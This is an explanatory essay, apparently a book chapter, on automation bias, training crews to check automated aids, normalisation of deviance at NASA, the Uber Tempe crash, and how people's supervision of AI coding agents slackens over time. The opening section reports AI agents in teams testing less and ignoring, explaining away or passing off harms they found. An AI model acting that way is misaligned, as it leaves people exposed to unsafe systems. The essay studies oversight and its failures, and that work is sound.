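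The teams' programs caught far fewer sepsis cases than the single agents' programs did for three of the models. The gap was about 59 percentage points for Mythos Preview, the most capable model tested, and about 35 points for two others. Two less capable models had gaps of only 1 and 5 points. On a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points. A developer therefore can't predict how a team will behave from the model's capability or from how the team did on another task.

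Srinivasan and colleagues had another Claude model read the records of each run. Agents in teams tested the complete program on real data less often, so they less often discovered that it was missing patients. When they did discover this, they more often ignored it, explained it away or left it to another agent. Across the five models, single agents scored 24 points higher than teams on the sepsis task. After the researchers adjusted for whether any agent had tested the program, found the harm and tried to fix it, the gap shrank to about 4 points. On the news task, these behaviours consistently explained part of the gap for only one model.

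One weakness of this analysis is that the model that read the records had access to each run's outcome. It was told to quote evidence for every judgement, but it may still have searched more closely for carelessness in the runs that ended badly.

The researchers then tried several remedies. Having agents review each other's work did not reliably help, even when the reviewers were told to look for safety problems in the whole system. A group chat helped somewhat with two models on the sepsis task but was unreliable overall. On that task, telling every coding agent that it was personally responsible for safety did not close the gap either.

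Naming one agent as safety lead, with authority to change any part of the program, worked better, though unevenly across models. The most reliable remedy was to combine a safety lead with a written safety specification from the manager agent. The specification did not make agents test more often, so Srinivasan and colleagues think it worked by making agents' individual decisions more cautious. For one model, the combination closed only part of the gap on the news task.

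These agents may just have been following instructions, rather than assuming, like bystanders, that somebody else would act. Each coding agent had one part of the program to write, and nobody had asked it to judge the whole, so responsibility for checking the whole program was unassigned rather than shared. Srinivasan and colleagues point out that staying within an assigned task is often sensible, because an agent that exceeds its instructions can do damage.

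Naming a safety lead fixes that kind of gap by making one person responsible for the whole system. Two pilots who are both already responsible for the whole aircraft have a different problem, and making one of them the safety lead could give the other a reason to check less.

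## What training changes and what it leaves unchanged

In Skitka's experiment with one- and two-person crews, having a second crew member did not significantly change how often the automated aid misled people, but one form of training did. An airline that buys the engine-monitoring aid could train its crews in at least five ways, which target different errors.

| Training | Error it targets | How it should work |
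|---|---|---|
| Operating the system | Wrong buttons, misread displays | Crews learn what the system does and practise until they respond quickly |
| An instruction to verify | Commission errors | Reading the gauge becomes a duty instead of an option |
| Lessons about automation bias | Omission and commission errors | Crews learn to expect the tendency in themselves and guard against it |
| Practice with a system that fails | Whichever error the practised failure causes | Crews stop expecting the system to be right every time |
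| Practice in coordinating as a team | Errors that one member could prevent by telling another | Sharing information early becomes a habit |

Airlines can't skip the first kind of training, but it can make commission errors more likely. Drills made the Patriot crews fast, but the crews also learned from them to act on the system's output without questioning it.

### Telling people to check

Skitka gave each of the 96 student crews one of three kinds of training. The first group received ordinary instruction and heard that they *could* check the aid's messages against the map and gauges. The second group heard that they *must* check every message. The third group heard this too, and learned that people tend to rely too much on automated aids, what omission and commission errors are, and how to avoid them.

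Crews given ordinary instruction followed an average of 3.84 of the aid's six wrong instructions. Those ordered to verify followed 3.31, and those taught about the two errors followed 2.59. Only the last group did significantly better than the others. An order to verify may still help, because with about 32 crews in each group, the data are also consistent with a real reduction of one error per crew. Results varied more among the crews ordered to verify, perhaps because some obeyed and others forgot.

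The lesson about automation bias therefore seems to have provided some benefit beyond the order alone. But crews who had just heard the lesson still followed 43% of the wrong instructions. Skitka did not retest them, so nobody knows how long the benefit lasted.

Half of the crews also saw the word "Verify" beside every instruction from the aid, but this prompt had no significant effect. Neither the training nor the prompt significantly changed omission errors. The prompt could hardly have reduced them, since it appeared only when the aid displayed a message.

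### Looking without seeing

Each instruction on the screen reminds a pilot of the rule to check it, but nothing reminds a pilot to look for a fault that the aid has failed to report. To catch such a fault, the students had to keep interrupting the joystick task to look at the gauges, and nearly every time they would have found nothing that the aid had not already announced.

The review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* found that people monitor automation poorly when manual tasks compete for their attention. This happens to experts as well as novices, and simple practice does not fix it. The review also concludes that training and instructions cannot prevent automation bias. They cannot eliminate it, but Skitka's lesson reduced commission errors by about a third.

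People can also carry out a check without taking in what they see. In *Misuse of automation* (2010), Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey had 88 engineering students supervise a spacecraft's simulated life-support system. An aid diagnosed each fault, and students could click on tanks, flow meters and graphs to see whether the diagnosis was right. The researchers warned all the students that the aid was imperfect and told them to always check it.

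At the end of the session, the aid gave a wrong diagnosis, and 11 students followed it. Six had not opened all the readings they needed. The other five had, but when the researchers questioned them immediately afterwards, four seemed to have taken in little or nothing from the readings. The fifth apparently noticed that the readings contradicted the diagnosis and followed the aid anyway.

Ordering people to verify can get them to open the right displays, but it is less likely to make them think about what they see. This also limits what an employer can learn from records of which displays a crew opened. All five of these students would have appeared careful in such records.

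### Practising with a system that fails

Hearing that a system can fail may be less persuasive than seeing it fail. Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey tested this in *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (2008), using an earlier version of the spacecraft simulator and 24 engineering students, one of whom they later excluded. All the students heard that the aid might fail and that they should cross-check it. For half of them, the aid also failed to report two of the ten faults during training, and the experimenter gave them feedback on how well they had detected faults.

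The students then worked for 100 minutes, during which 14 faults occurred. The aid did not report the tenth or the thirteenth, and it misdiagnosed the fourteenth. Of the students who had only heard a warning, 80% missed the first unreported fault, compared with 18% of those who had seen the aid fail in training. Those who had seen it fail also looked at more readings while the aid was reporting no faults, about 19 a minute compared with 14.

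The difference had almost disappeared by the second unreported fault, which 22% of the warned group and 18% of the others missed. The warned students seem to have learned about as much from one failure on the job as the others had learned from training. The training was valuable because it helped people catch the first real failure, which matters a great deal if that failure could crash an aircraft.

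The training did not reduce commission errors. About 74% of the students followed the wrong diagnosis, with almost no difference between the groups, even though all of them had already seen the aid fail twice. They had apparently learned to distrust its alarm but not its diagnoses.

The same laboratory had already tried the reverse, giving students false diagnoses in training. Bahner and colleagues report that those students checked later diagnoses more thoroughly but didn't monitor the system more when the aid gave no diagnosis. Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, report that only 21% of participants in that experiment followed a wrong diagnosis at the end. That was about five people, too few to show whether the training reduced errors as well as increasing checks.

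The larger experiment by Reichenbach and colleagues suggests that experiencing a failure early can make people less likely to follow a later wrong diagnosis. Of the 44 students who had met a wrong diagnosis at the start of the session, two followed the wrong one at the end, compared with nine of the 44 who had not. In the groups that worked longest, students who had seen the early failure opened 97% of the readings they needed, against 92% for the others, and did not take significantly longer over their checks.

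It is partly good that the effect is so specific, because a pilot with calibrated trust should doubt the aid in icing without doubting it about oil pressure. But it also means that a training department has to stage a failure of every function, as Bahner and colleagues recommend. The department can only stage failures that somebody has thought of, so this practice may do little for a crew in a situation nobody planned for, such as flying into volcanic ash.

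People also have to find out that the system was wrong. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026), participants answered reasoning questions and then discussed five of them with a chatbot. The chatbot always argued for the right answer with some participants and for the wrong answer with others. When participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, the reliable chatbot persuaded them 67% of the time and the unreliable one 21%.

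Without that feedback, the chatbot that was always wrong persuaded people 48% of the time, and the one that was always right was no more persuasive, at 38%. Five conversations give people little time to learn how reliable a chatbot is, but many people who use AI at work never find out which of its answers were wrong. They may learn less about its failures from months of use than from an afternoon in a simulator where an instructor reveals each one.

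### Training a team of three

Johnson, Demir and colleagues (2021), in *The Impact of Training on Human–Autonomy Team Communications and Trust Calibration*, tested training on whole teams. They used the same simulated drone task as McNeese and colleagues, again with two participants and an experimenter posing as the "synthetic" pilot. Thirty teams each trained in one of three ways, then flew five 40-minute missions.

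Ten teams learned only the basic task. Another ten had coordination training, in which the pilot demonstrated good communication during a practice mission by asking for or sending essential information after 20 seconds instead of 60. The last ten had trust-calibration training, in which they learned that the pilot was "still in development" and prone to mistakes, and that they might have to keep trying to reach it. During practice the pilot was slow to answer, and a researcher suggested resending the message in case the pilot had malfunctioned.

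In later missions, the researchers caused failures in the equipment, such as a blank display, and in the pilot, such as misunderstanding messages. The table compares each kind of training with basic training.

| Measure | Coordination training | Trust-calibration training |
|---|---|---|
| Overcoming the pilot's failures | Better | No better |
| Overcoming equipment failures | No better | No better |
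| Efficiency in photographing targets | Better | No better |
| Information sent, relative to requests for it | Higher | No higher |
| Agreement with "I trusted the pilot" after the last mission | No clear difference | Higher |
| Longer trust questionnaire | No clear difference | No clear difference |

Johnson and colleagues had instead expected coordination training to help with equipment failures and trust-calibration training to help with the pilot's failures. They suggest that coordination training taught a fixed routine, which was enough to get through to a confused pilot. A blank display required people to improvise, for example by getting the missing numbers from someone who didn't normally supply them.

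It is also doubtful whether the second kind of training calibrated anyone's trust. At the end, just after the pilot had flown towards enemy territory and lied about it, teams with this training trusted it more than the other teams did. Johnson and colleagues' interpretation is that trust survived the failures because people expected them. But all the teams had the same pilot, and the experiment did not establish how much trust it deserved. The teams with basic training, whose trust was lower, may have been better calibrated.

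Trust also had little chance to affect performance, because a team that distrusted the pilot could not take over the drone's controls. The useful skill was therefore persistence. With ten teams in each group, the study could also have missed some real effects. The result for coordination is still encouraging, because the pilot's behaviour in a single practice mission influenced how two people communicated for the next five missions.

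### Doctors who had taken the course

Many organisations now offer courses in *AI literacy*, the knowledge and skills to use AI critically. The EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, required organisations that supply or use AI systems to take measures to give their staff sufficient AI literacy.

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a 2025 trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course on what language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the answers. Each doctor had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. Half of the doctors received recommendations without errors, and the other half received a set in which the researchers had planted errors in three of the six.

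NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* describes two groups of doctors, one given sound AI recommendations and the other given recommendations with errors in three cases. About 70% of each group consulted the recommendations. Blinded reviewers gave the doctors' reasoning an average score of 84.9% with sound advice and 73.3% with the flawed advice, a gap of 14 points after statistical adjustment. If the whole loss came from the three cases with errors, it averaged about 28 points in each. The leading diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases with sound advice and 76.1% with the flawed advice.

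The course did not make these doctors immune, but the trial can't show whether it helped. The plan Akhtar (2025) registered in *Trust or Verify?* had every doctor take the course first, so there was no untrained group for comparison. Untrained doctors might have lost 25 points, or the same 14 points that these doctors lost.

Some of the gap may also come from the loss of good advice rather than from automation bias. Doctors in the first group had correct advice on all six cases, while those in the second had it on only three. A doctor in the second group who rejected every planted error would still have had no useful help with the other three cases. A third group working without ChatGPT would have made it possible to separate the harm of bad advice from the loss of good advice.

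A later trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, tested whether information about ChatGPT's accuracy could help doctors who already had AI training. The 72 doctors each diagnosed six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, and the recommendations for three of the cases contained planted errors. Half of the doctors also saw how accurate ChatGPT was on a benchmark, along with an accuracy rating and a coloured traffic light for each case, which the researchers derived from three language models. These doctors scored 7.6 points higher than the others (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

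A general course can teach doctors that a model makes mistakes, but the traffic light gave them evidence about *which* recommendations were wrong. Distrusting all of ChatGPT's advice would probably have lowered their scores on the three cases where it was right. However, a doctor who relies on the light is depending on a second automated aid, and a green light beside a wrong diagnosis could make the error harder to catch.

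### What AI literacy seems to change

Other recent work suggests that AI literacy affects how people use AI more than how much they use it. *Four Types of LLM Reliance and Their Predictors Among Undergraduate Writers* (2026) finds this pattern at one American university, where the amount of reliance depended mainly on students' motivation. It recommends that teachers aim for critical use rather than lower use. The evidence is correlational, so a course in AI literacy might not produce the same pattern.

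*Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (2026) tested a two-hour workshop for middle-school pupils. The workshop changed how they used a language model for a science task, at least in the short term. The paper calls for researchers to measure what people do as well as what they report about themselves. That seems wise after an experiment like Reichenbach's, where opening every reading did not guarantee that someone had read it.

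Training may improve how people use a model but still leave them with poor evidence. Koyuturk, Guidotti and Ognibene (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Contextual Sycophancy*, studied conversations in which a model picked up users' mistakes and repeated them as advice. Training users in AI literacy and prompting improved the advice by making the model less likely to copy their wrong answers directly, but their errors still got into it. A person who checks an opinion against such a model may hear that opinion repeated rather than get independent evidence, much like the captains who all heard the same sales presentation.

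A little knowledge of AI might even do harm. RAND's *Your New Teammate Is a Machine. Are You Ready?* (2025) cites a study of decision aids in health care in which people with moderate knowledge of AI over-relied on it more often than novices or experts did. A short course could therefore make novices more likely to over-rely on AI, although people who choose to learn a moderate amount may differ from those whose employers send them on a course.

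*Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) suggests giving people plain summaries of how a model is likely to perform, since a benchmark score of 85% means little to an everyday user.

### Less trust or better calibration

A course that makes people reject more wrong advice may also make them reject more correct advice. Suppose an aid gives 100 instructions, 90 of them correct. Before training, a crew follows 95% of the correct instructions and 60% of the wrong ones. Course A makes the crew more suspicious of everything, while course B teaches it to recognise the aid's mistakes. The table shows the total damage if following a wrong instruction does 9 units of damage and overriding a correct one does 1, and if each does 1 unit.

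| | Right instructions followed | Wrong instructions followed | Damage (costs 9 and 1) | Damage (costs 1 and 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 95% | 60% | 58.5 | 10.5 |
| After course A | 80% | 45% | 58.5 | 22.5 |
| After course B | 95% | 45% | 45 | 9 |

Course A leaves total harm unchanged when following a wrong instruction is nine times as harmful as a needless override, and more than doubles it when the two are equally harmful. In a study that counted only commission errors, both courses would look equally effective.

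The report on Skitka's crew experiment gives the crews' omission and commission errors but not how they responded to the aid's correct instructions. The students who had learned about automation bias may have become better at spotting wrong instructions, or may have ignored more instructions of every kind.

People can also trust AI less and still rely on its bad advice. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) describes a study in which a warning about AI as a source reduced people's general trust in it but not the influence of AI-generated misinformation on their reasoning. Measuring only trust, with a questionnaire, would have made the warning look effective.

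Raees and Papangelis adopt a definition of appropriate reliance as the ability to tell correct advice from incorrect advice and to act on the difference. To show that training improves this ability, a study must give both correct and incorrect advice to a trained group and an untrained group. The two ratios from the first section, relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance, would then show whether training raised one at the expense of the other. For a monitoring aid, researchers would also have to include faults that the aid fails to report and record how often people check for faults when it reports none.

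Researchers could also make the aid reliable about oil pressure but unreliable in icing, then measure whether training widens the difference in how often crews follow it in the two cases. Repeating the test some months later would show whether any benefit lasts.

### Crew resource management

Most of this training tries to change what one person knows or expects. *Crew resource management* (CRM), the teamwork training that airlines give their crews, also tries to change what people expect of each other. In *Crew Resource Management for Automated Teammates (CRM-A)*, Shively, Lachter and colleagues trace CRM to the 1970s, when aircraft had become so reliable that most new accidents involved crew mistakes. One airliner ran out of fuel, and another crashed while a faulty landing-gear indicator distracted its crew.

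The early courses borrowed from business schools and assessed pilots' personalities and leadership styles. Pilots did not much like them, and the attitude changes they sought were hard to measure or carry over into the cockpit. Over about two decades, airlines moved towards teaching behaviour that instructors can see. Crews now practise it on full simulated flights, and instructors assess it alongside flying skills at every training session.

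Crew resource management (CRM) training establishes norms. Shively and colleagues describe CRM as a set of standard procedures for working with other people, which helps to explain how pilots who have never met can form a crew within minutes. A first officer learns from her instructor's approval that she ought to point out a captain's mistake, and the captain expects her to do so because he has had the same training.

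Older generations of pilots had to appear nearly perfect, and they tended to play down their errors because they were penalized for admitting them. Crews now learn in training that everyone will make errors and that the team's job is to catch them in time. An airline that teaches this convincingly also teaches psychological safety.

The "verbalize, verify, monitor" routine makes checking a shared task. A pilot who wants to shut down the left engine says so first, the other pilot confirms that this is the right action, and both watch what happens. A missing announcement is obvious to the other pilot, whereas a student privately told to verify can skip the check without anyone noticing. The routine still fails if the second pilot confirms the action by reading the aid's message instead of the gauge.

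CRM training does not always prevent automation bias. The professional pilots in Skitka's companion study had presumably received it, but they still made both kinds of error. Shively and colleagues credit teamwork with contributing to aviation's safety record, but aircraft and instruments also improved over the same decades.

They propose extending CRM to automated teammates in two main ways. The first is communication in both directions, so a pilot can tell the system something its sensors cannot detect, such as which airport is near a good hospital, and ask for the reasoning behind its advice. The second is a *working agreement*, which sets out in advance who does what and under which conditions. An agreement might let the engine aid reduce power by itself but require a pilot to read the gauge aloud before the aid shuts down an engine.

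Crews would also brief the system before a flight, and the pilot in command would train extensively on what it can and cannot do. The crew and the system would monitor each other, and the system might take control if a pilot became incapacitated. Shively and colleagues support these design proposals with examples, not experiments.

Assertiveness may be the hardest part of CRM to transfer to automated teammates. CRM teaches junior crew members to speak up and captains to listen, because captains used to ignore good warnings. Fear of the captain doesn't stop an automated teammate from giving a warning, so Shively and colleagues ask how it could get the attention of someone who isn't listening, as a colleague might by touching their shoulder. A more insistent aid could prevent some needless overrides, but a captain who has learned to take every warning from a teammate seriously may find it harder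 to overrule the aid when it is wrong.

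## How checking declines after long periods without failure

Pilots trained to read a gauge aloud before acting on an automated aid's message will probably do so in their first month. After a year in which the gauge and the message have always agreed, the check may feel like a waste of time. One pilot skips it on a busy descent, nothing goes wrong, and the other pilot doesn't object. If enough crews do the same, skipping the check becomes the descriptive norm across the fleet, even though the airline's manual still requires the check.

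Crews that notice no failures for a year may have correctly learned that the aid is reliable, or they may only have stopped looking for its mistakes. They will find it hard to tell which, because they would notice no failures in either case.

### Challenger and the normalisation of deviance

The sociologist Diane Vaughan developed the idea of the *normalisation of deviance* by studying NASA's decision to launch the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart in January 1986, killing seven astronauts. In *Targets for Firefighting Safety*, Vaughan (1997) explains that a group normalises a deviation when it first sees some evidence as a sign of danger and then, after consideration, officially reinterprets it as acceptable.

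The evidence in this case was damage to the O-rings, which sealed the joints of the shuttle's booster rockets. Engineers had expected no damage, but when it appeared, they analysed and accepted it because a second ring would back up the first. Vaughan considers this the critical decision because it became the precedent for accepting more damage later. Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study* adds that the engineers' repeated fixes seemed to work, because the shuttle kept returning.

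The engineers could easily explain away later warnings. After a flight with damage, several would come back with none. A launch in January 1985, after three nights at about 20°F, produced the worst damage so far, but the engineers couldn't show that cold had caused it and did not expect such weather again. By the middle of that year the rings were eroding on every flight. The engineers found this reassuring, because they had changed how they positioned the rings and predicted that this would cause more erosion.

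On the eve of the launch, the forecast was colder than for any earlier flight. Engineers at Morton Thiokol, the booster contractor, recommended against launching below 53°F, the temperature of the coldest launch so far. They made the case in a teleconference of 34 people at three sites, using charts prepared in a hurry. The charts were inconsistent, with some data suggesting that the rings would hold at 30°F and some showing problems at 75°F.

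NASA's managers attacked the engineers' analysis. The agency's norms required quantitative evidence for any recommendation, so to stop the launch, engineers with one worrying observation in effect had to prove that the flight was unsafe in conditions that nobody had tested. Vaughan thinks, with hindsight, that NASA should have required such evidence to launch but accepted an engineer's concern as enough reason not to.

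Four Thiokol managers then reversed the recommendation. When NASA's managers asked whether anybody had more to say, nobody spoke. The other two sites didn't know that the engineers in Utah still objected. The engineers didn't know that the senior decision-maker at NASA's Marshall centre had been making a list of people to call to cancel the launch.

Vaughan found that the managers had followed every NASA rule for launch decisions. In her phrase "normalization of deviance", the deviance was the hardware's failure to perform as its designers had predicted. Many people now use the phrase for staff who drift away from a safety procedure, such as the pilots who skip the gauge. Both uses describe a group that gets used to something it once thought dangerous. An automated aid gives advice, unlike an O-ring, but a crew could get used to its false messages in the same way, by deciding that the first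 one was harmless and then expecting more.

### When a good record justifies fewer checks

Checking less can also be sensible. A check is worth the effort only if the system fails often enough, and a long record of good performance is evidence that it doesn't. Checking less because of that evidence is warranted learning. A team can test whether it is learning in this way by writing down in advance what it expects of the system and what result would make it check more. If the system meets that standard for long enough, the team has a reason to check less. If the system misses the standard and the team changes the standard in response, the team may be normalising deviance. The shuttle engineers expected no damage and revised that expectation when they found some. They had an analysis to support the revision, so they sincerely thought they were learning.

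How long is long enough? Suppose a system fails with probability *p* on each use, independently of the other uses. The chance that it gets through *n* uses without failing is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of p at which such a clean run would happen only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

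p ≈ 3/n.

After 300 uses without failure, a system's failure rate could still be as high as about 1% (the 95% upper confidence bound), though it may be far lower.

Whether 1% is good enough depends on how much damage following a wrong instruction does. If it does 9 units of damage, as in the earlier examples, a team that stops checking loses at most about 0.09 units per use on average, so it can drop any check that takes effort worth more than that. If it does 90 units, the average loss could be as high as 0.9 units per use, and a check that takes effort worth 0.5 units may still be worth keeping after the same 300 uses.

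The bound holds only if conditions stay the same. After three hundred correct messages in clear weather, a crew still knows very little about how reliable the messages will be in volcanic ash. Before Challenger's last launch, the shuttle had returned safely from 24 missions, none of which had launched in such cold. Even if those missions had all been alike, the bound on the chance of losing a shuttle would have been about 12%.

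A run of uses without a noticed failure is also weaker evidence of safety when the team is less likely to notice failures. If a team would notice only one failure in five, 300 such uses count as about 60, and the upper bound on the failure rate is 5%. Now suppose a team notices 80% of failures during its first 300 uses, then relaxes and notices 20% during the next 300. If it has noticed no failures, its 600 uses count as only 240 + 60 = 300, so the bound is 1%, not the 0.5% it would calculate by assuming it would have noticed every failure.

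Incentives can also make accident records unreliable. In a workshop session described in the National Academies' *Safety in Context* (2025), Cristina Banks of the University of California, Berkeley, warned that rewarding people for having no accidents can discourage them from reporting accidents.

### The Uber crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an SUV that Uber was using to test an automated driving system killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs the last few seconds before the crash.

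The system detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact but never identified her as a pedestrian. It had no provision for people who cross outside a crosswalk. It classified her variously as a vehicle, a bicycle and something else, and each time the label changed, it discarded her previous positions. It determined that a collision was imminent 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber had designed it to delay hard braking for one second at that point, in case the alarm was false and so that the operator could take over.

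The operator was looking down towards her phone, which was streaming a television show. She looked up about a second before impact and began to steer 0.02 seconds before it. According to the NTSB, an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to see the pedestrian and start to respond. Earlier in the trip, on the same stretch of road, she had looked down for 26.5 seconds straight without incident.

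She had completed the route 73 times with the system driving. Even if it had needed no help on any of those runs, which the NTSB does not claim, the upper bound on its failure rate would be about 4% per run. Uber's whole fleet had driven the route about 50,000 times, but that record is weaker evidence than its size suggests, because the software was still in development and only runs in which somebody walked out in front of the car are relevant. If that happened on one run in a thousand, the fleet had met 50 such cases. Even if the system had handled all 50 correctly, the upper bound on its failure rate in such cases would be 6%.

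The NTSB attributed the operator's distraction to *automation complacency*, which means monitoring an automated system too little, typically because it rarely fails. That is plausible, but nobody can show that her attention declined over her 73 runs, and she may have watched her phone from the start. Investigators found no evidence that Uber had looked at any video of her before the crash.

The decline in Uber's checking is better documented. Until the autumn of 2017, two people rode in each car, one ready to take over and the other noting unusual events on a laptop. Uber then gave both jobs to one person, reasoning that a new tablet had made the note-taking easier. This let it put more cars on the road. A second person does not always improve checking, but one in the passenger seat would almost certainly have noticed a television show playing. Uber had also switched off Volvo's emergency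 braking while Uber's system was driving, because the two systems' radars might interfere with each other. In Volvo's simulations, that braking avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations of how the woman might have moved.

Uber filmed its operators, but supervisors seldom watched the recordings, and usually only after somebody reported a problem. Between April 2017 and February 2018 they still caught 18 operators breaking the ban on phones. Uber retrained nine and dismissed nine. Finding so many violations with so little checking was a reason to check every operator, but Uber treated them as a problem with those 18 people. The operator in Tempe had a clean disciplinary record and had received a reward for her performance in the last quarter of 2017. Because supervisors seldom checked, her clean record was weak evidence that she followed the rules, just as an automated aid's clean record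 is weak evidence of reliability when nobody checks the aid.

After the crash, Uber put the second person back and installed a camera system that sounds a chime and alerts a supervisor when the operator looks away for several seconds.

### How people supervise AI agents as they gain experience

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) uses usage data to describe how closely people supervise Claude Code, an agent that writes and runs software. At the time, the agent asked for permission before each action by default. New users let it approve all its own actions in about 20% of sessions. Experienced users did so in more than 40%, a level they reached after roughly 750 sessions, according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of its turns (stretches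 of continuous work), compared with 5% for new users.

Anthropic interprets this as a change of method, in which experienced users still supervise the agent but save their attention for moments when it matters. Someone who approves every step can object when the agent asks, while someone who lets it run has to interrupt it.

The interruptions are consistent with that reading but don't prove it. Suppose the agent goes wrong in 10% of its turns and users interrupt 9% of turns. Users catch 90% of the mistakes if every interruption responds to one, but only 45% if half of the interruptions just add information or change the request. The count also leaves out new users' refusals at the permission prompt, so total supervision could have fallen while interruptions rose. People who reach 750 sessions liked the agent enough to keep using it, and they may have trusted it more from the beginning.

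Data from another company have a similar gap. Jellyfish Research's *AI Agent Autonomy* reports that people were active for no more than 30% of the time in 83% of the longest agent runs, compared with 9% of the short ones. Run length alone explains part of the difference, since one minute of typing is half of a two-minute run but 1% of a 100-minute run. Jellyfish also cannot distinguish an interruption from a user adding context, and it did not measure users' experience.

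Anthropic's later figures look more like complacency. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans the agent proposes. The approval rate alone doesn't show complacency, because nearly all the actions may be safe, and the rejected plans suggest that users still think when the question deserves it. Stronger evidence comes from a test that Anthropic commissioned with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through each session, one permission prompt displayed a clearly dangerous command instead of the real one. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

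Warranted learning explains that result poorly. Fifty harmless prompts put an upper bound of only about 6% on the rate of harmful ones, and the text that the testers approved contained the evidence of danger. However, they were working on somebody else's project in a test environment, so they had little to lose. Anthropic does not report randomizing when the switch happened, so the testers who had already seen 50 prompts may have been those who click quickly. The decline also happened within a session, not over months. And Anthropic published the test to justify a new default in which an automated classifier reviews the agent's actions. The classifier blocked 89% of the same commands, far more than the testers did, but it gives users even less reason to check.

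The best evidence of change over months comes from public software projects. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people through 11,429 reviews of code changes proposed by AI agents in the first seven months of 2025. Reviewers approved 27.9% of the changes in the first tenth of their reviews and 42.4% in the last tenth. Their comments fell by 22%, from 1.01 per review to 0.79. Approvals of human-written changes in the same projects fell over the same period, from 37.8% in January to 29.1% in June, so reviewers were not becoming more lenient in general. The agents' changes were not getting smaller either, so size does not explain the rise in approvals.

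Yu and colleagues think reviewers were mainly getting used to approving. They reason that reviewers who had rationally come to trust the agents would approve more but inspect just as deeply. This is doubtful, because reviewers who know that code is usually good have reason to inspect it less, and better code leaves less to comment on. The agents received updates during those months, so their code may have improved, and the study didn't measure its quality. Approvals did follow each reviewer's experience more closely than the calendar date, which is some evidence that better agents weren't the whole explanation. But teams may also have learned which tasks to give the agents.

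Both readings can be right about the same person, who might click through permission prompts without reading them and still study the finished code. For repeated prompts, the evidence favors complacency. None of these studies counted the mistakes that users missed in their own work, so we still don't know whether experienced users catch fewer of the important mistakes.

### The objection from hindsight

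Accident investigators work backwards from a failure, so they may find a decline in checking before most accidents just because such declines are common. If checking declines in eight out of ten teams, whether or not they have an accident, investigators will find a decline before about eight in ten accidents, even if it causes none of them.

Hindsight also makes warnings look clearer than they were. Vaughan makes this point against the usual story of Challenger, in which reckless managers ignored an obvious danger. The damage after the cold launch of January 1985 looked like a strong warning only after the disaster a year later. Vaughan tried to avoid hindsight by going through NASA's records in order and asking how each event looked at the time. This helps explain what the engineers thought, but it covers only one group, chosen because of its disaster. NASA expected every shuttle to come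 back with some damage that engineers would have to analyse. Most of the anomalies they accepted did not destroy a shuttle, and a study of the one that did cannot establish how often accepting an anomaly is a mistake.

To answer the objection, researchers would have to choose teams before anyone knew which would have accidents. From the first week, they would record how often each team checks its system and how reliable that system really is. They could then test whether teams whose checking fell by more than the system's record justified went on to miss more failures. Accidents are too rare to use as the measure. If one team in a thousand has an accident each year, a year-long study of 500 teams will probably include none. Researchers could instead plant errors and count how many each team misses.

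The study of code reviewers partly meets this standard because its reviewers were not chosen in response to an accident, but it did not measure how many errors they missed. Anthropic counted missed errors in its test but followed people for only one session. A better study would plant errors in the work that several hundred reviewers check over a year and randomly vary the agent's reliability. If reviewers caught fewer planted errors as the months passed, even when the agent's reliability had not improved, hindsight could not explain the decline.

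### What a team can track before an accident

The share of planted errors that people catch is the most direct measure of whether checking has declined. An airline can display wrong messages in a simulator, and a software company can alter the command shown in an approval prompt without running it. The share caught also helps correct the 3/n upper limit on the failure rate, which assumes that the team notices every failure.

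A catch rate based on only a few planted errors is unreliable, though. A team that catches 18 of 20 has a catch rate of 90%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 68% to 99%. To have a good chance of detecting a fall from 90% to 80%, the team would need about 200 planted errors in each period. People who know about the test may look harder than usual, or learn to recognise the planted errors. Planted errors, like the failures that trainers stage, cover only the kinds of error somebody has thought of.

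Approval rates are easier to collect but ambiguous on their own, so they are more useful alongside the catch rate. If approvals rise and people still catch planted errors, the team may have learned to trust a good system, but if the catch rate falls, something is wrong, even if the system's record looks good.

The wording of reviewers' comments seems to be a poor early warning that checking is declining. Yu, Liu and Zhang (2026), in *Beyond Lexical Metrics*, looked for such a warning in code reviews, using measures such as the variety of words and the number of references to specific code. None declined steadily as reviewers gained experience. The one clear pattern over time was that approval rates changed before the specificity of comments did, which is the wrong order for a warning. A program that compared the meaning of comments could tell a reviewer's later comments from earlier ones,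 but only slightly better than always guessing "later" (an F1 of 0.74 against 0.71). The program also detects changes in style, which don't necessarily mean that reviewers are taking less care.

Supervisors can watch a random sample of the work instead of waiting for a complaint. Uber already had the cameras to do this. A sample can show whether an operator looked at the road, though not whether she took in what she saw. Monitoring can also change the behaviour it records. At the National Academies workshop, the psychologist Tara Behrend described surgical students who were so afraid of an AI training system recording their mistakes that they performed unnaturally.

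A team can also log each time it accepts a result that it would previously have investigated. The shuttle engineers had a reason for each decision, so a log might not have changed any single one. But Vaughan found that they did not notice how far their decisions had together shifted what they accepted, and someone reading the entries in order might have noticed.
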